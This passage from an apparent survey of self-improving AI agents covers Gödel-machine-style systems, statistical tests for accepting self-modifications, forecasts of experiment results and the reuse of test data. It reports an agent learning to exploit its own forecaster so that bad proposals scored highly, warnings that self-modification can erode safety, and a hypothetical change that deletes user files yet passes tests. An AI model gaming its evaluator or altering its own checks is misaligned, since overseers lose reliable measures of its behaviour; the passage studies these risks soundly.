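After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the gain fell from 24.0 to 16.5 points. A score on 50 tasks is typically 6 or 7 points away from the true rate, and choosing the best of many such scores could easily produce a drop this large. But most of the gain was real, and the best SWE-bench version also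 scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection.

The archive matters because useful changes can look bad at first. In the SWE-bench run, versions from rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but their later descendants beat all their predecessors. A rule that accepts only immediate improvements would have discarded the lower-scoring versions.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) instead score a version together with all its descendants, dividing the total number of tests they passed by the total number they took. Suppose version A passes 12 of 20 tests and its children pass 8 of 40, while version B passes 8 of 20 and its children pass 28 of 40. A's own score is higher, at 60% to B's 40%. With the children included, B leads with 36 of 60 to A's 20 of 60, so the system is more likely to choose B as the next parent. It chooses by Thompson sampling,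 which draws a random plausible success rate for each version and picks the version with the highest rate, so versions with little data still get a chance.

On two benchmarks, this pooled score had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with how well a version's later descendants did. The scores that guided two earlier systems had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. The improvement in the final agents was less clear. The best agent solved 56.7% of a 60-task set, against 53.3% and 50.0% for the earlier systems. That is two tasks more than the next best, and it used much less computing time.

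At the end of a run, Wang and colleagues choose the final agent by comparing a low percentile of each agent's estimated success rate, which is a form of pessimism. With the 5th percentile, an agent that passed 50 of 60 tests gets about 74% and one that passed 6 of 6 gets about 65%, so they would choose the agent with more tests.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true promise of each version could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that the agent can repeat tests without side effects, and that proofs use no resources. Schmidhuber designed his machine for a single life, which is a much harder setting, and real systems can only estimate promise.

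Later systems have raised the scores and let the agent change more of itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases edits on comparisons between tasks and between branches of the archive, and raised a small model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that generates instructions for the next edit, but in *Hyperagents* (2026) the agent can rewrite that procedure too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes AIDE², which keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

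### A limited budget for mistakes

A benchmark score alone gives no guarantee. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds one by separating the search for changes from the decision to keep them. The agent may use forecasts, old test results or anything else to choose a candidate. It then commits to that candidate and the rules of the test before collecting new evidence, and adopts the candidate only if the new evidence passes a strict statistical test.

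The test for attempt k may accept a change that doesn't help with a probability of at most α(k). The agent chooses these allowances so that they never add up to more than a total δ. The chance that it ever accepts a non-improving change is then at most

α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + … ≤ δ,

because the separate chances can at most add up, as in the earlier correction for many candidates. Here the number of attempts can be unlimited. If the agent measures every change by the same score, its true performance never falls, with probability at least 1 − δ.

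One way to divide the budget is α(k) = 6δ/(π²k²), which adds up to δ over all attempts because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets about 0.030, or 61% of the budget. The last column of the table uses a formula from Wu and colleagues to give a number of paired comparisons that is enough for an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of 5 percentage points. Each comparison runs both versions on the same task.

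| Attempt | Allowed chance of a false acceptance | Sufficient comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 7,900 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 9,700 |
| 10 | 0.00030 | 13,500 |
| 100 | 0.0000030 | 18,700 |

The evidence needed to accept a change grows slowly with the number of attempts but quickly as the gain gets smaller. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many comparisons. Sharper tests need fewer comparisons, but the number grows at the same rate.

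Failed attempts use up allowances too, so it still matters which changes the learned model selects for testing. If the first nine are useless, the tenth faces a limit of 0.0003. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each attempt is limited in a certain way, such as by a fixed cap on the number of win-or-lose comparisons, the agent will eventually stop accepting changes. To keep improving, it may have to run larger and larger tests.

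The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The agent draws the test items after it has fixed the candidate and the rules of the test.
- It reserves each allowance before it sees any results, counts interrupted attempts, and never restarts the count.
- It installs exactly the version that it tested.
- The score and the mix of test items stay the same from one attempt to the next (the claim that performance never falls needs this).
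- No proposed change can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

The last assumption means that self-improvement can't change part of the system. A new evaluator needs its own justification, because passing under the old rules doesn't show that the new rules are sound. The system in *who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) reuses the Huxley-Gödel score and also keeps its evaluator fixed.

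The agent must also test the thing it plans to adopt. If a new training procedure produces one good network, testing that network gives little evidence about the next network the procedure will produce. To approve the procedure, the agent has to run it several times and compare the results.

### What the budget achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested the budget on a small numerical problem. An agent adjusts how finely a program divides an interval to calculate the area under a curve. The score is the share of 36 curves whose area the program gets right to within 0.001. They ran each rule 2,000 times, for 40 rounds each time.

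| Acceptance rule | Runs that accepted a non-improving change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after a positive 8-comparison screen | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each change at a 5% limit | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm within a total budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation stopped the agent from accepting bad changes, but it took about nine times as many comparisons and raised the final score by only 2 points. The total budget did no better than a separate 5% limit for each change. With a stricter accuracy target, the quick screen made no mistakes, so confirmation only added comparisons.

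In simulations with a mix of helpful, useless and harmful changes, the budget lowered the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. But the agent ended with a lower score in all four settings. In one setting, where no change gained more than 0.10, it accepted 0.32 helpful changes per run and ended with a score of 0.031, while an agent with a separate 5% limit for each test accepted 1.30 and ended with 0.121. Nearly all the mistakes that the budget prevented were changes with no effect, so the agent gave up about three-quarters of its improvement mainly to avoid harmless changes.

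The third experiment trained an image classifier. In each of two rounds, the system trained three versions with different learning rates, picked the best on development data, and compared it with the present version on 25,000 newly drawn test items. In the first round, the development data showed a gain of 11.69 points and the new test showed 11.95, so the system adopted the change. A separate set of images later showed a gain of 11.99 points. In the second round, the development data showed a gain of 0.43 points but the new test showed a loss of 0.02, so the system kept the present version. The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern, because choosing the best of three scores inflates the measured gain by a small amount, which hardly affects a gain of 12 points but can account for all of a gain of half a point. Two rounds are far too few to show how often the system would make mistakes over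 a long run.

### Betting on a change

An agent could save effort by stopping a test as soon as the result was clear, but with an ordinary statistical test, repeated checking raises the chance of wrongly accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a betting test that allows early stopping. The agent runs its present version and the candidate on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a wealth of 1, which rises by 50% each time only the candidate is right and falls by 50% each time only the present version is right. The agent accepts the candidate when its wealth reaches 20.

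Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so the candidate needs at least eight wins to be accepted. If it loses once, it needs ten.

If the candidate is no better than the present version, it wins each of these questions with a probability of at most one half, and the wealth changes on average by a factor of at most

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.

The average wealth therefore never rises above 1, no matter when the agent stops. If the wealth had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, an agent that stopped there would average more than 1, which is impossible. So a candidate that doesn't help has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however often the agent checks the results.

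This limit applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless changes may accept up to five of them on average. It could combine the bet with the budget above by accepting attempt k only once its wealth reaches 1/α(k). The first attempt would then need at least nine straight wins, the tenth 20 and the hundredth 32. ZayxShawn decided not to correct across rounds after one method of doing so sometimes missed a real improvement entirely.

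In the experiments, small language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters answered school mathematics questions, and another model proposed edits to their instructions. The agent tested each edit on the same 40 questions. ZayxShawn then checked the accepted edits on 120 others and counted an acceptance as false if the score on those didn't rise. In one setting, the instructions contained a harmful sentence that an edit could remove. In the other, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance keeps any edit that raises the score on the 40 questions.

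| Setting and model size | Greedy: accepted per run | Greedy: false | PACE: accepted per run | PACE: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable flaw, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | 0% |
| Removable flaw, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | 0% |
| No large gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No large gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | 33% |
| No large gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | none accepted |

The two figures of 33% are weak evidence, because PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run on average. Greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's true accuracy by 4.9 points, while PACE left it unchanged. When there was a flaw to remove, PACE found the correction and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy rule. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions also made no false acceptances in that case, so that result doesn't depend on betting. The main advantage of betting is that the agent doesn't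 have to guess in advance how many questions it will need. The proof treats each candidate's questions as fresh evidence, but the agent reused the same 40 questions throughout the run.

### Missed improvements

In those experiments, removing the flaw raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Smaller gains are much harder to confirm. Suppose the two versions differ on 8 of the 40 questions. The candidate is accepted only if it wins all eight. If it wins 80% of such questions on average, a gain of 12 points, it has only a 17% chance of acceptance. When ZayxShawn made the flaw milder, removing it raised accuracy by about 18 points. PACE gained 14 of those points on average. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, but 17% of the edits it accepted were harmful.

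More questions don't always help, because a candidate that wins less than 63% of the questions on which the versions differ usually loses wealth over time. When the versions differ on a fifth of all questions, the test therefore misses most true gains below about 5 points. An agent that bets a tenth of its wealth instead of half can detect gains of little more than 1 point, but then even a candidate that wins every time needs 32 wins to pass.

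In the running example, the change with the best of 16 forecasts is worth 0.79 points on average. If the old and new versions differ on a tenth of all tasks, an efficient test at the first attempt's limit of 0.030 needs about 12,000 paired comparisons to have an 80% chance of accepting a gain of that size. An agent that improves through many small edits may not be able to run that many comparisons for each one. It could test several edits together, but it might then accept a bad edit because a good one outweighs it.

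The time a test takes depends on the kind of agent. For the image classifier, training took about four hours in total and each confirmation test about half a minute, so strict confirmation added almost no time. A coding agent may have to make many calls to a language model for every test task. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

### What the test doesn't measure

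A dangerous change can pass even a perfect test of average performance. Suppose a change raises the success rate by 5 points but deletes a user's files once in 10,000 tasks. A test with 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the deletion, and a score that counts only completed tasks may not reflect a deletion even if one occurs. Wu and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't limit catastrophic losses. Zhang and colleagues warn that when a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could make the agent less safe with each generation. They ran their agents in isolation with time limits and kept a record of every change.

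A short test can also miss how a change affects later self-improvement. This matters most for changes to the part of the agent that proposes edits, because they may not improve performance on current tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the test scores that guided earlier systems were only weakly related to how well a version's descendants performed. An agent can test for these effects by letting a changed version produce several generations before deciding whether to accept the change, but each decision then takes many more trials.

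## How well AI agents predict the results of their own changes

An agent can check its forecasts with real tests, but in machine-learning research a single test may mean training a whole model. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, note that one run can take up to nine hours on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, wanted to train an agent by trial and error to propose better ways of training language models, which could require scoring 25,600 proposals. Testing each proposal would take 45 hours on an Nvidia B200 chip, so testing them all would take about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million. They used forecasts instead, which by their accounting cost less than $1,000.

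Research agents therefore increasingly forecast the results of many experiments and run only a few. These studies measure how accurate the forecasts are. Most of the studies cover programs or training recipes that an agent writes, which stand in here for changes to the agent itself. The agents make the same kind of forecast as in Xie and colleagues' system. But a competition program doesn't propose the next change, as a modified agent would, and a bad program can't damage the agent that wrote it.

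### Forecasts for 288 ideas

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five language models to predict the effects of 288 ideas on eight MLE-bench tasks. For each task, they started with a working program that would have ranked near the middle of the human competitors. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four ideas for changing it, then two more for each of the four resulting programs. The model that proposed an idea also wrote the code for it, and the researchers ran each resulting program once. These three models and two others, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, then predicted the new score from the task, the old program and its score, the idea and the exact code change.

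Some runs failed and some predictions were unusable, which left 269 ideas. Because the tasks use different scoring units, Bansal and colleagues divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. They plotted predicted changes against actual ones and fitted a straight line for each model. R² is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual changes account for. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, when the actual change is one σ larger.

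| Model | R² | Slope | Direction predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

All five models did better than chance, but even the best one's R² was about 0.5. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on a task about toxic comments and 0.39 on one about dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. An agent that checked its forecasts on one kind of task could therefore badly misjudge how far to trust them on another.

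More reasoning helped the three strongest models but made little difference to the two weakest. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. Giving the models a description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5.

Some of the errors were large. For the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the starting classifier's penalty on large weights ten times stronger, as a change that would probably make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would worsen by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1.00σ.

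The forecasts would be of little use if the result depended mostly on which model wrote the code. Bansal and colleagues checked this by having Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas. In 58 of the 66 cases, the two results were within 0.25σ. The exceptions were mainly ideas that left important choices open and runs in which one model's code stopped training early.

### Why a model can underestimate changes and still overstate the winner

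Every slope in the table is below 1, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes. When an idea improves the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of about 1.2σ on average. This seems to contradict the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen change does worse than predicted.

The slope gives the average predicted change for ideas with a given actual change. An agent choosing an idea needs the reverse, which is the average actual change for a given predicted change. To get that, it has to fit actual changes as a function of predicted ones.

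The slope of this second line follows from the published figures, although Bansal and colleagues don't calculate it. Let A be the actual change and P the predicted one. The slope in the table is cov(P, A)/var(A), where cov is the covariance (a measure of how two quantities vary together) and var is the variance. R² is cov(P, A)²/[var(P) × var(A)]. Dividing R² by the slope leaves

cov(P, A)/var(P) = R²/slope.

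If P and A follow a joint normal distribution, this ratio is the expected actual change per unit of predicted change, with both measured relative to the average idea. It is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80, for Opus 5.5 and 0.13/0.21, or about 0.62, for Kimi K3. It is the weight w from the discussion of shrinkage, estimated from real experiments.

Under the same assumption, the predictions have a standard deviation of slope/√R², in units of σ. For Opus 5.5 that is 0.61/0.70 = 0.87. The best of 16 independent predictions is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that uses Opus 5.5 to choose among 16 ideas therefore expects 0.87 × 1.766 = 1.54σ but gets 0.80 × 1.54 = 1.24σ. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

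| Model | Actual change per unit predicted | Predicted change for the best of 16 | Its expected actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.80 | 1.54σ | 1.24σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.72 | 1.57σ | 1.13σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 1.60σ | 1.09σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.72 | 1.04σ | 0.75σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.62 | 1.03σ | 0.64σ |

All five models underestimate the largest changes and also overstate the change they would pick. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1 in the original plot. Its slope would equal its R², because it would shrink each prediction just enough to be right on average. The five models' slopes are all higher than their R² values, so their predictions are too extreme for how accurate they are. An agent that scaled up its predictions because of the low slopes would make the overstatement worse.

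Random variation in the training runs doesn't explain the gap. It adds noise to the actual changes, which lowers R² and the slope in the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same.

The way Bansal and colleagues collected the ideas matters more, because it probably made the results easier to predict. They asked for changes that would improve the score in one half of the cases, and for plausible changes that would worsen it in the other half. The results are therefore probably more spread out than those of an agent's ordinary proposals, which makes them easier to predict. Suppose that the results of ordinary proposals vary half as much and that Opus 5.5's predictions scatter just as widely around the fitted line. R² then falls from 0.49 to 0.19, and each unit of predicted change brings only 0.32 units of actual change. The best of 16 ideas has a predicted change of 1.22σ and an expected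 actual change of 0.39σ, so the agent gets about a third of what it predicted instead of four-fifths.

The calculation also measures everything relative to the average idea, so it doesn't show whether the average idea helps at all. That depends on which model proposes the ideas. When Bansal and colleagues asked for improvements, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's.

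### Whether models favour their own ideas

An agent might also be too optimistic about its changes because they are its own. Earlier studies found that language models acting as judges rate their own answers more highly, although part of that preference disappears once researchers account for answer quality.

Bansal and colleagues found no such preference in their forecasts. For each idea, they measured how far the proposing model's prediction lay above that model's fitted line, and compared this with the same measure for the other four models. This accounts for differences in the quality of ideas and for models that predict high results for everything. On average, models rated their own ideas 0.01σ higher than the others did, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ. The overstatement calculated above can therefore be explained without a preference for models' own ideas.

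However, Bansal and colleagues asked only for a number that a single run could check. An agent may also have to judge things it can't easily measure, such as whether a new version of itself writes better research plans, and their study doesn't test that. If models favour their own work in such cases, as the earlier studies of judges suggest they might, an agent could keep its own version when a better one was available.

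### Picking the best of several programs

An agent often needs to know only which candidate is better, not by how much. Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better program in 18,438 pairs that agents had written for 26 tasks. The better of the two models tested, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 61.5% of the time after reading the code and a report on the data. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

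Even when Zheng and colleagues ran both programs and chose the one with the higher score on validation data (data set aside from training), that program did better on the final test in only 72.2% of pairs. The language model's improvement over guessing was about half as large as the improvement from running the programs, which takes hours of computing.

Picking the best of a longer list is harder. With five programs, the language model ranked the best one first only 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that searches for the best change faces this harder problem, often with far more than five candidates.

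Zheng and colleagues used the forecasts in an agent called ForeAgent. It writes ten candidate programs, compares them in pairs, accepts a comparison only if the model's stated confidence is high enough, and runs the winner. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best performance about six times as fast as an agent that runs everything, and it beat 6% more of the human competitors.

Past results can improve the forecasts considerably. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. They gave a language model some of the results and asked it to predict the others. Across five research settings, records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate comparison, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to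 0.73.

Records mattered more than extra reasoning or the choice of model. In one setting, raising reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. With records, the weakest of 13 models outperformed the strongest without them. This supports the Bayesian case for routine changes.

Wang and colleagues also had models use their forecasts to pick three of 16 candidates. Records from the same setting reduced the gain the models missed by an average of 58%. But a forecaster that is more accurate overall doesn't always choose better. In the setting about the speed of a running model, the language model with records was off by 1.3 tokens per second on average, while a simple method that copies the results of similar past changes was off by 13.2. Yet the simple method's choices missed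 only 1.6 tokens per second of possible gain, compared with 2.5 for the language model's. Average accuracy over all candidates can therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent chooses when it adopts only the top candidate.

In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose between programs without first predicting the results of running them. They prove that a selector that first predicts the results of a run can't outperform the best selector that chooses directly from the same information. They trained their selector on about 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run. Inside three research agents, it cut the average time per task by a factor of 4.4 to 7.5, and average scores rose or stayed within 0.01 of their old level.

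A selector that picks a change without estimating its gain can't overstate that gain, but it can still pick a bad change. An agent that uses one to improve itself would also have to include its present version among the options, or it would adopt a change in every round. It would also have no estimate of the gain to weigh against the resources or risk the change involves.

### When to run the experiment anyway

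A forecaster that can identify its likely errors can save real runs for those cases. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the records of 497,056 programs, more than half of which had crashed. Given a new program and a description of the data, the model predicts the program's output, including any error messages and the final validation score.

The small model's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general-purpose model that Ko and colleagues tried. Its predicted score was within 5% of the real one in 78.1% of cases. Much of that accuracy in predicting scores comes from training on the same tasks, because copying the score of the most similar past program was accurate in 55.6% of cases. On three tasks missing from its training data, the small model matched the output only 53.3%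 of the time, so forecasts about new kinds of self-changes may also be less accurate.

The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely kind of outcome, such as a clean run or a particular type of error. Predictions of every kind were more accurate when this confidence was higher. But the confidence mainly concerns whether and how a program will fail, so the model could give a program a very high probability of running cleanly and still predict its score badly.

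Ko and colleagues use the confidence twice. First, one of their five search methods adds a bonus for uncertainty when it chooses what to try, as agents usually do when they can test before adopting. It ranks programs by

predicted relative gain + β × (1 − confidence).

With β = 0.5, a program with a predicted gain of 10% and a confidence of 0.95 scores 0.125. One with a predicted gain of 5% and a confidence of 0.70 scores 0.20, so the search picks the second. In a separate comparison with β = 1, the bonus for low confidence raised the share of human competitors the agent beat in its final result from 38.6% to 45.4%.

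Second, the agent runs the chosen program only if confidence is below a threshold. Otherwise it uses the predicted output to plan its next edit. The table compares each search method with and without this gate, over 17 tasks with three runs each. Results are the percentage of human competitors beaten, ± standard error.

| How the agent chooses among four candidates | Without gate | With gate | Change | Hours of real runs saved |
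|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revises one program repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | +4.1 ± 6.4 | 2.61 ± 0.55 |
| Compares programs in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | +1.2 ± 4.1 | 2.71 ± 0.34 |
| Merges programs into a new one | 47.5 | 52.1 | +4.7 ± 1.3 | 3.16 ± 0.37 |
| Takes the highest predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | +2.7 ± 2.1 | 2.89 ± 0.47 |
| Adds the uncertainty bonus | 52.1 | 51.1 | −0.9 ± 2.4 | 2.67 ± 0.48 |

Every method saved 30% to 40% of the time the agent would have spent on real runs. The changes in performance are mostly too small to distinguish from chance, except for the method that merges programs. An agent without forecasts beat 45.4% of competitors and spent 9.9 hours on real runs.

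As an exception to the gate, the agent always runs a program with a higher predicted score than any before it, however confident the forecast. This matters a great deal for the optimizer's curse because it uses real runs on the programs that most need checking. The agent also chooses its final program by real validation score, so an overrated program wastes a run but can't be chosen on its forecast alone.

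Ko and colleagues checked the accuracy of their forecasts on a fixed collection of programs. That check can't show how far the predicted scores of the chosen programs exceeded the real ones, and they didn't measure this overstatement directly. Their results are good evidence that forecasts can save time when the final choice is based on real runs, but they provide only weak evidence about what would happen without those runs.

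### Training an agent on predicted results

Training an agent on forecasts is a much harder test, because each round makes the agent better at producing whatever the forecaster scores highly. *DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) simulated the slow steps of data-science work and ran the quick ones for real. Training an agent this way was about 14 times as fast as running every step for real. The agent scored 13.8 before training, 17.7 after training with the simulator and 18.1 after training with real runs.

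Yet the simulator correctly predicted which of two finished programs would do better only 51.8% of the time on a sample of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, barely above chance. It predicted whether code would run at all with 95% accuracy, so the agent probably learned mostly to write programs that work. When a general-purpose language model served as the simulator instead, the trained agent scored 10.9, below its score before training. Training lasted only ten steps, so the result with the better simulator is weak evidence that the agent wouldn't exploit the simulator over a longer run.

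*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) compared training an agent on predicted scores with training it on real ones. The predictions came from an untrained copy of the agent's own language model. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the larger of the paper's two agents beat on two sets of new tasks.

| Source of the scores in training | Chip-hours | First set | Second set |
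|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Forecasts only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Forecasts and about 10% real runs, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Forecasts alone gave the agent most of the benefit of real runs, so forecast errors reduced the improvement but did not eliminate it. With real runs added but no correction, the agent still did worse than one trained only on real runs (16.8 versus 29.5).

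Two corrections were responsible for the improvement. One fits a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, which is a flexible kind of shrinkage. The other gives real runs more weight when the converted predictions are less accurate. Yang and colleagues prove that a constant bias in the predictions limits performance in a way that more training can't fix. With a steady supply of real runs, the correction keeps reducing this bias.

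The correction curve can never fall as the predicted score rises, so it can't reverse the ranking of two programs. If the forecaster scores a bad program above a good one, the correction can at most give them equal scores. It would therefore be a weak defence against an agent that had found a class of bad programs with high predicted scores.

### What happens as the search continues

Lin and colleagues' study is the most direct evidence because it tracks predicted and real gains during training. A language model with 27 billion parameters learned to propose changes to the training of much smaller language models. A stronger model predicted the gain from each proposal after reading the results of 100 real experiments, and training rewarded the proposals with the highest predictions. In one version, the stronger model used the same 100 results throughout. In the other, the researchers paused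 training several times, ran about 30 to 40 of the proposals with the highest predictions, and added the results to the stronger model's records.

The researchers also regularly ran new proposals on tasks that neither version had used in training. With fixed records, the forecaster's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% at first to 37% after 128 training steps. Errors unrelated to the true gains could have reduced its accuracy to 50%, but no lower. The agent had learned to exploit the forecaster by making proposals that the forecaster ranked in the wrong order.

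The forecaster also increasingly overstated gains, which Lin and colleagues measured in units based on the typical spread of results for each task. With fixed records, the average predicted gain exceeded the real one by about 2 units at step 96. With updated records, the gap was 0.85 units at that step and fell to 0.17 after another update, while the forecaster still picked the better proposal 61% of the time. Using only the original records, it picked the better of these same later proposals 44% of the time, so the improvement came from the new records.

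The original records contained nothing about changing the number of tokens per training update in a small model called NanoChat. The forecaster predicted that this change would produce a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 units, but it actually produced a loss of about 1.46. At the start, about 30% of the agent's proposals for NanoChat included the change. With fixed records, that share rose to 79% by step 64. In the version that added real runs to the records, the first addition included seven runs with this change, five of which made the model worse. The forecaster then predicted a loss of 1.66 units, and the share fell to 8%.

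The choice of which proposals to run made a large difference. The table compares three ways to choose them, each with 200 real runs. The gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text.

| How the agent used the 200 real runs | Average real gain per proposal |
|---|---|
| 100 at the start, then 100 of the highest-rated proposals | 17.1 |
| 100 at the start and 100 more random ones before training | 14.8 |
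| 100 at the start, then 100 random proposals during training | 10.8 |

Before training, the agent's average proposal made the small models worse by 7.9, so all three versions learned something useful, even the one that collected no new results during training. Running the highest-rated proposals worked best, probably because doing so exposed the overestimates that training would otherwise have reinforced.

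Random runs could even do harm. One of them tested a change to how a model called OLMo combines information from different words, and the change happened to improve that task by 1.43%. This single real test led the forecaster to overestimate the change, and it switched from predicting a loss to predicting a gain. By step 96, the change appeared in 53% of the agent's proposals for new OLMo tasks, where it made the models worse on average.

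## Whether real tests stay reliable when they are reused

A single lucky test result misled the forecaster in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Larger test sets reduce the effect of luck, but an agent that keeps reusing the same items can still gradually accumulate changes that scored well by chance.

A version's score on a finite set of items is its true accuracy plus an error that depends on how well the version happens to suit those items. At a true accuracy of 60%, the error is typically about 12 points with 16 items and 3 points with 256. The error averages zero for a version fixed in advance. But running the same version on the same items again gives nearly the same error, so a reused test set resembles a learned model. Both predict real performance with errors that persist across repeated evaluations, so a search for high scores tends to select versions whose errors are favourable.

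An agent can also use its scores on a test to infer some of the answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and an agent that knows nothing submits 100 random sets of answers. The best set scores about 62.5%. If the agent then reverses every set that scored below 50% and takes the majority answer to each question, it scores about 79% on this test but still only 50% on new questions. A correction for picking the best of 100 candidates would cover the best random set's excess of 12.5 points, but not the majority vote's excess of 29 points.

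*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) calls the reuse of test data adaptive when the choice of what to test next depends on earlier results from the same data. The usual corrections assume that the list of candidates doesn't depend on the test items. A self-improving agent breaks this assumption whenever it builds on a change that scored well on those items.

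### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

In October 2026, Hu and Tang measured how this luck builds up in a simple loop. A small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model receives its current instruction and four mistakes, then writes four new instructions. The loop scores these on a selection set, which stays the same for the whole run, and adopts the best one if it scores higher than the current one. A held-out set of 600 items, which never influences the loop, measures the real improvement. The tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

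Their model splits the error in a measured gain into two parts. For candidate k,

measured gain = true gain + c + η(k).

Here c is the error that all four candidates share, and η(k) is the error specific to candidate k. In most of the runs, η(k) made up about half of the error variance.

Suppose an agent tests four candidate changes on the same 16 items and picks the one with the highest measured gain. Each measured gain has a standard error of 8 points, half of the error variance is shared by all four candidates, and the true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points. The measured gain of the chosen candidate then overstates its true gain by 4.4 points on average. An agent that treated all of the error as independent between candidates would expect an overstatement of 7.0 points and discount the gain too much. With 256 items, the standard error falls to 2 points and the average overstatement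 to 0.4 points.

Hu and Tang checked the model on runs in which they also scored every candidate on the held-out set. On 16-item tests, the winner's real lead over the average of its batch was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the task and model. Across all the test sizes they tried, the model's predictions of this share were off by about 6 percentage points on average.

### When a measured gain is large enough

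The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC, where between 75% and 100% of the first candidates beat the starting instruction. After that, most rewrites made the instruction worse. Only 4% to 39% of later candidates improved on the current version, and the average loss ranged from 0.2 to 13.5 points. Stronger models proposed better first rewrites, but most of their later ones still made the instruction worse.

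This matters for the acceptance rule, because a small measured gain is probably luck if most proposals are bad. Let μ be the average true gain of a proposal (m in the earlier shrinkage formula), s the spread of true gains and e the standard error of a measured gain. If the candidates share no error, the expected true gain is positive only when

measured gain > −μe²/s².

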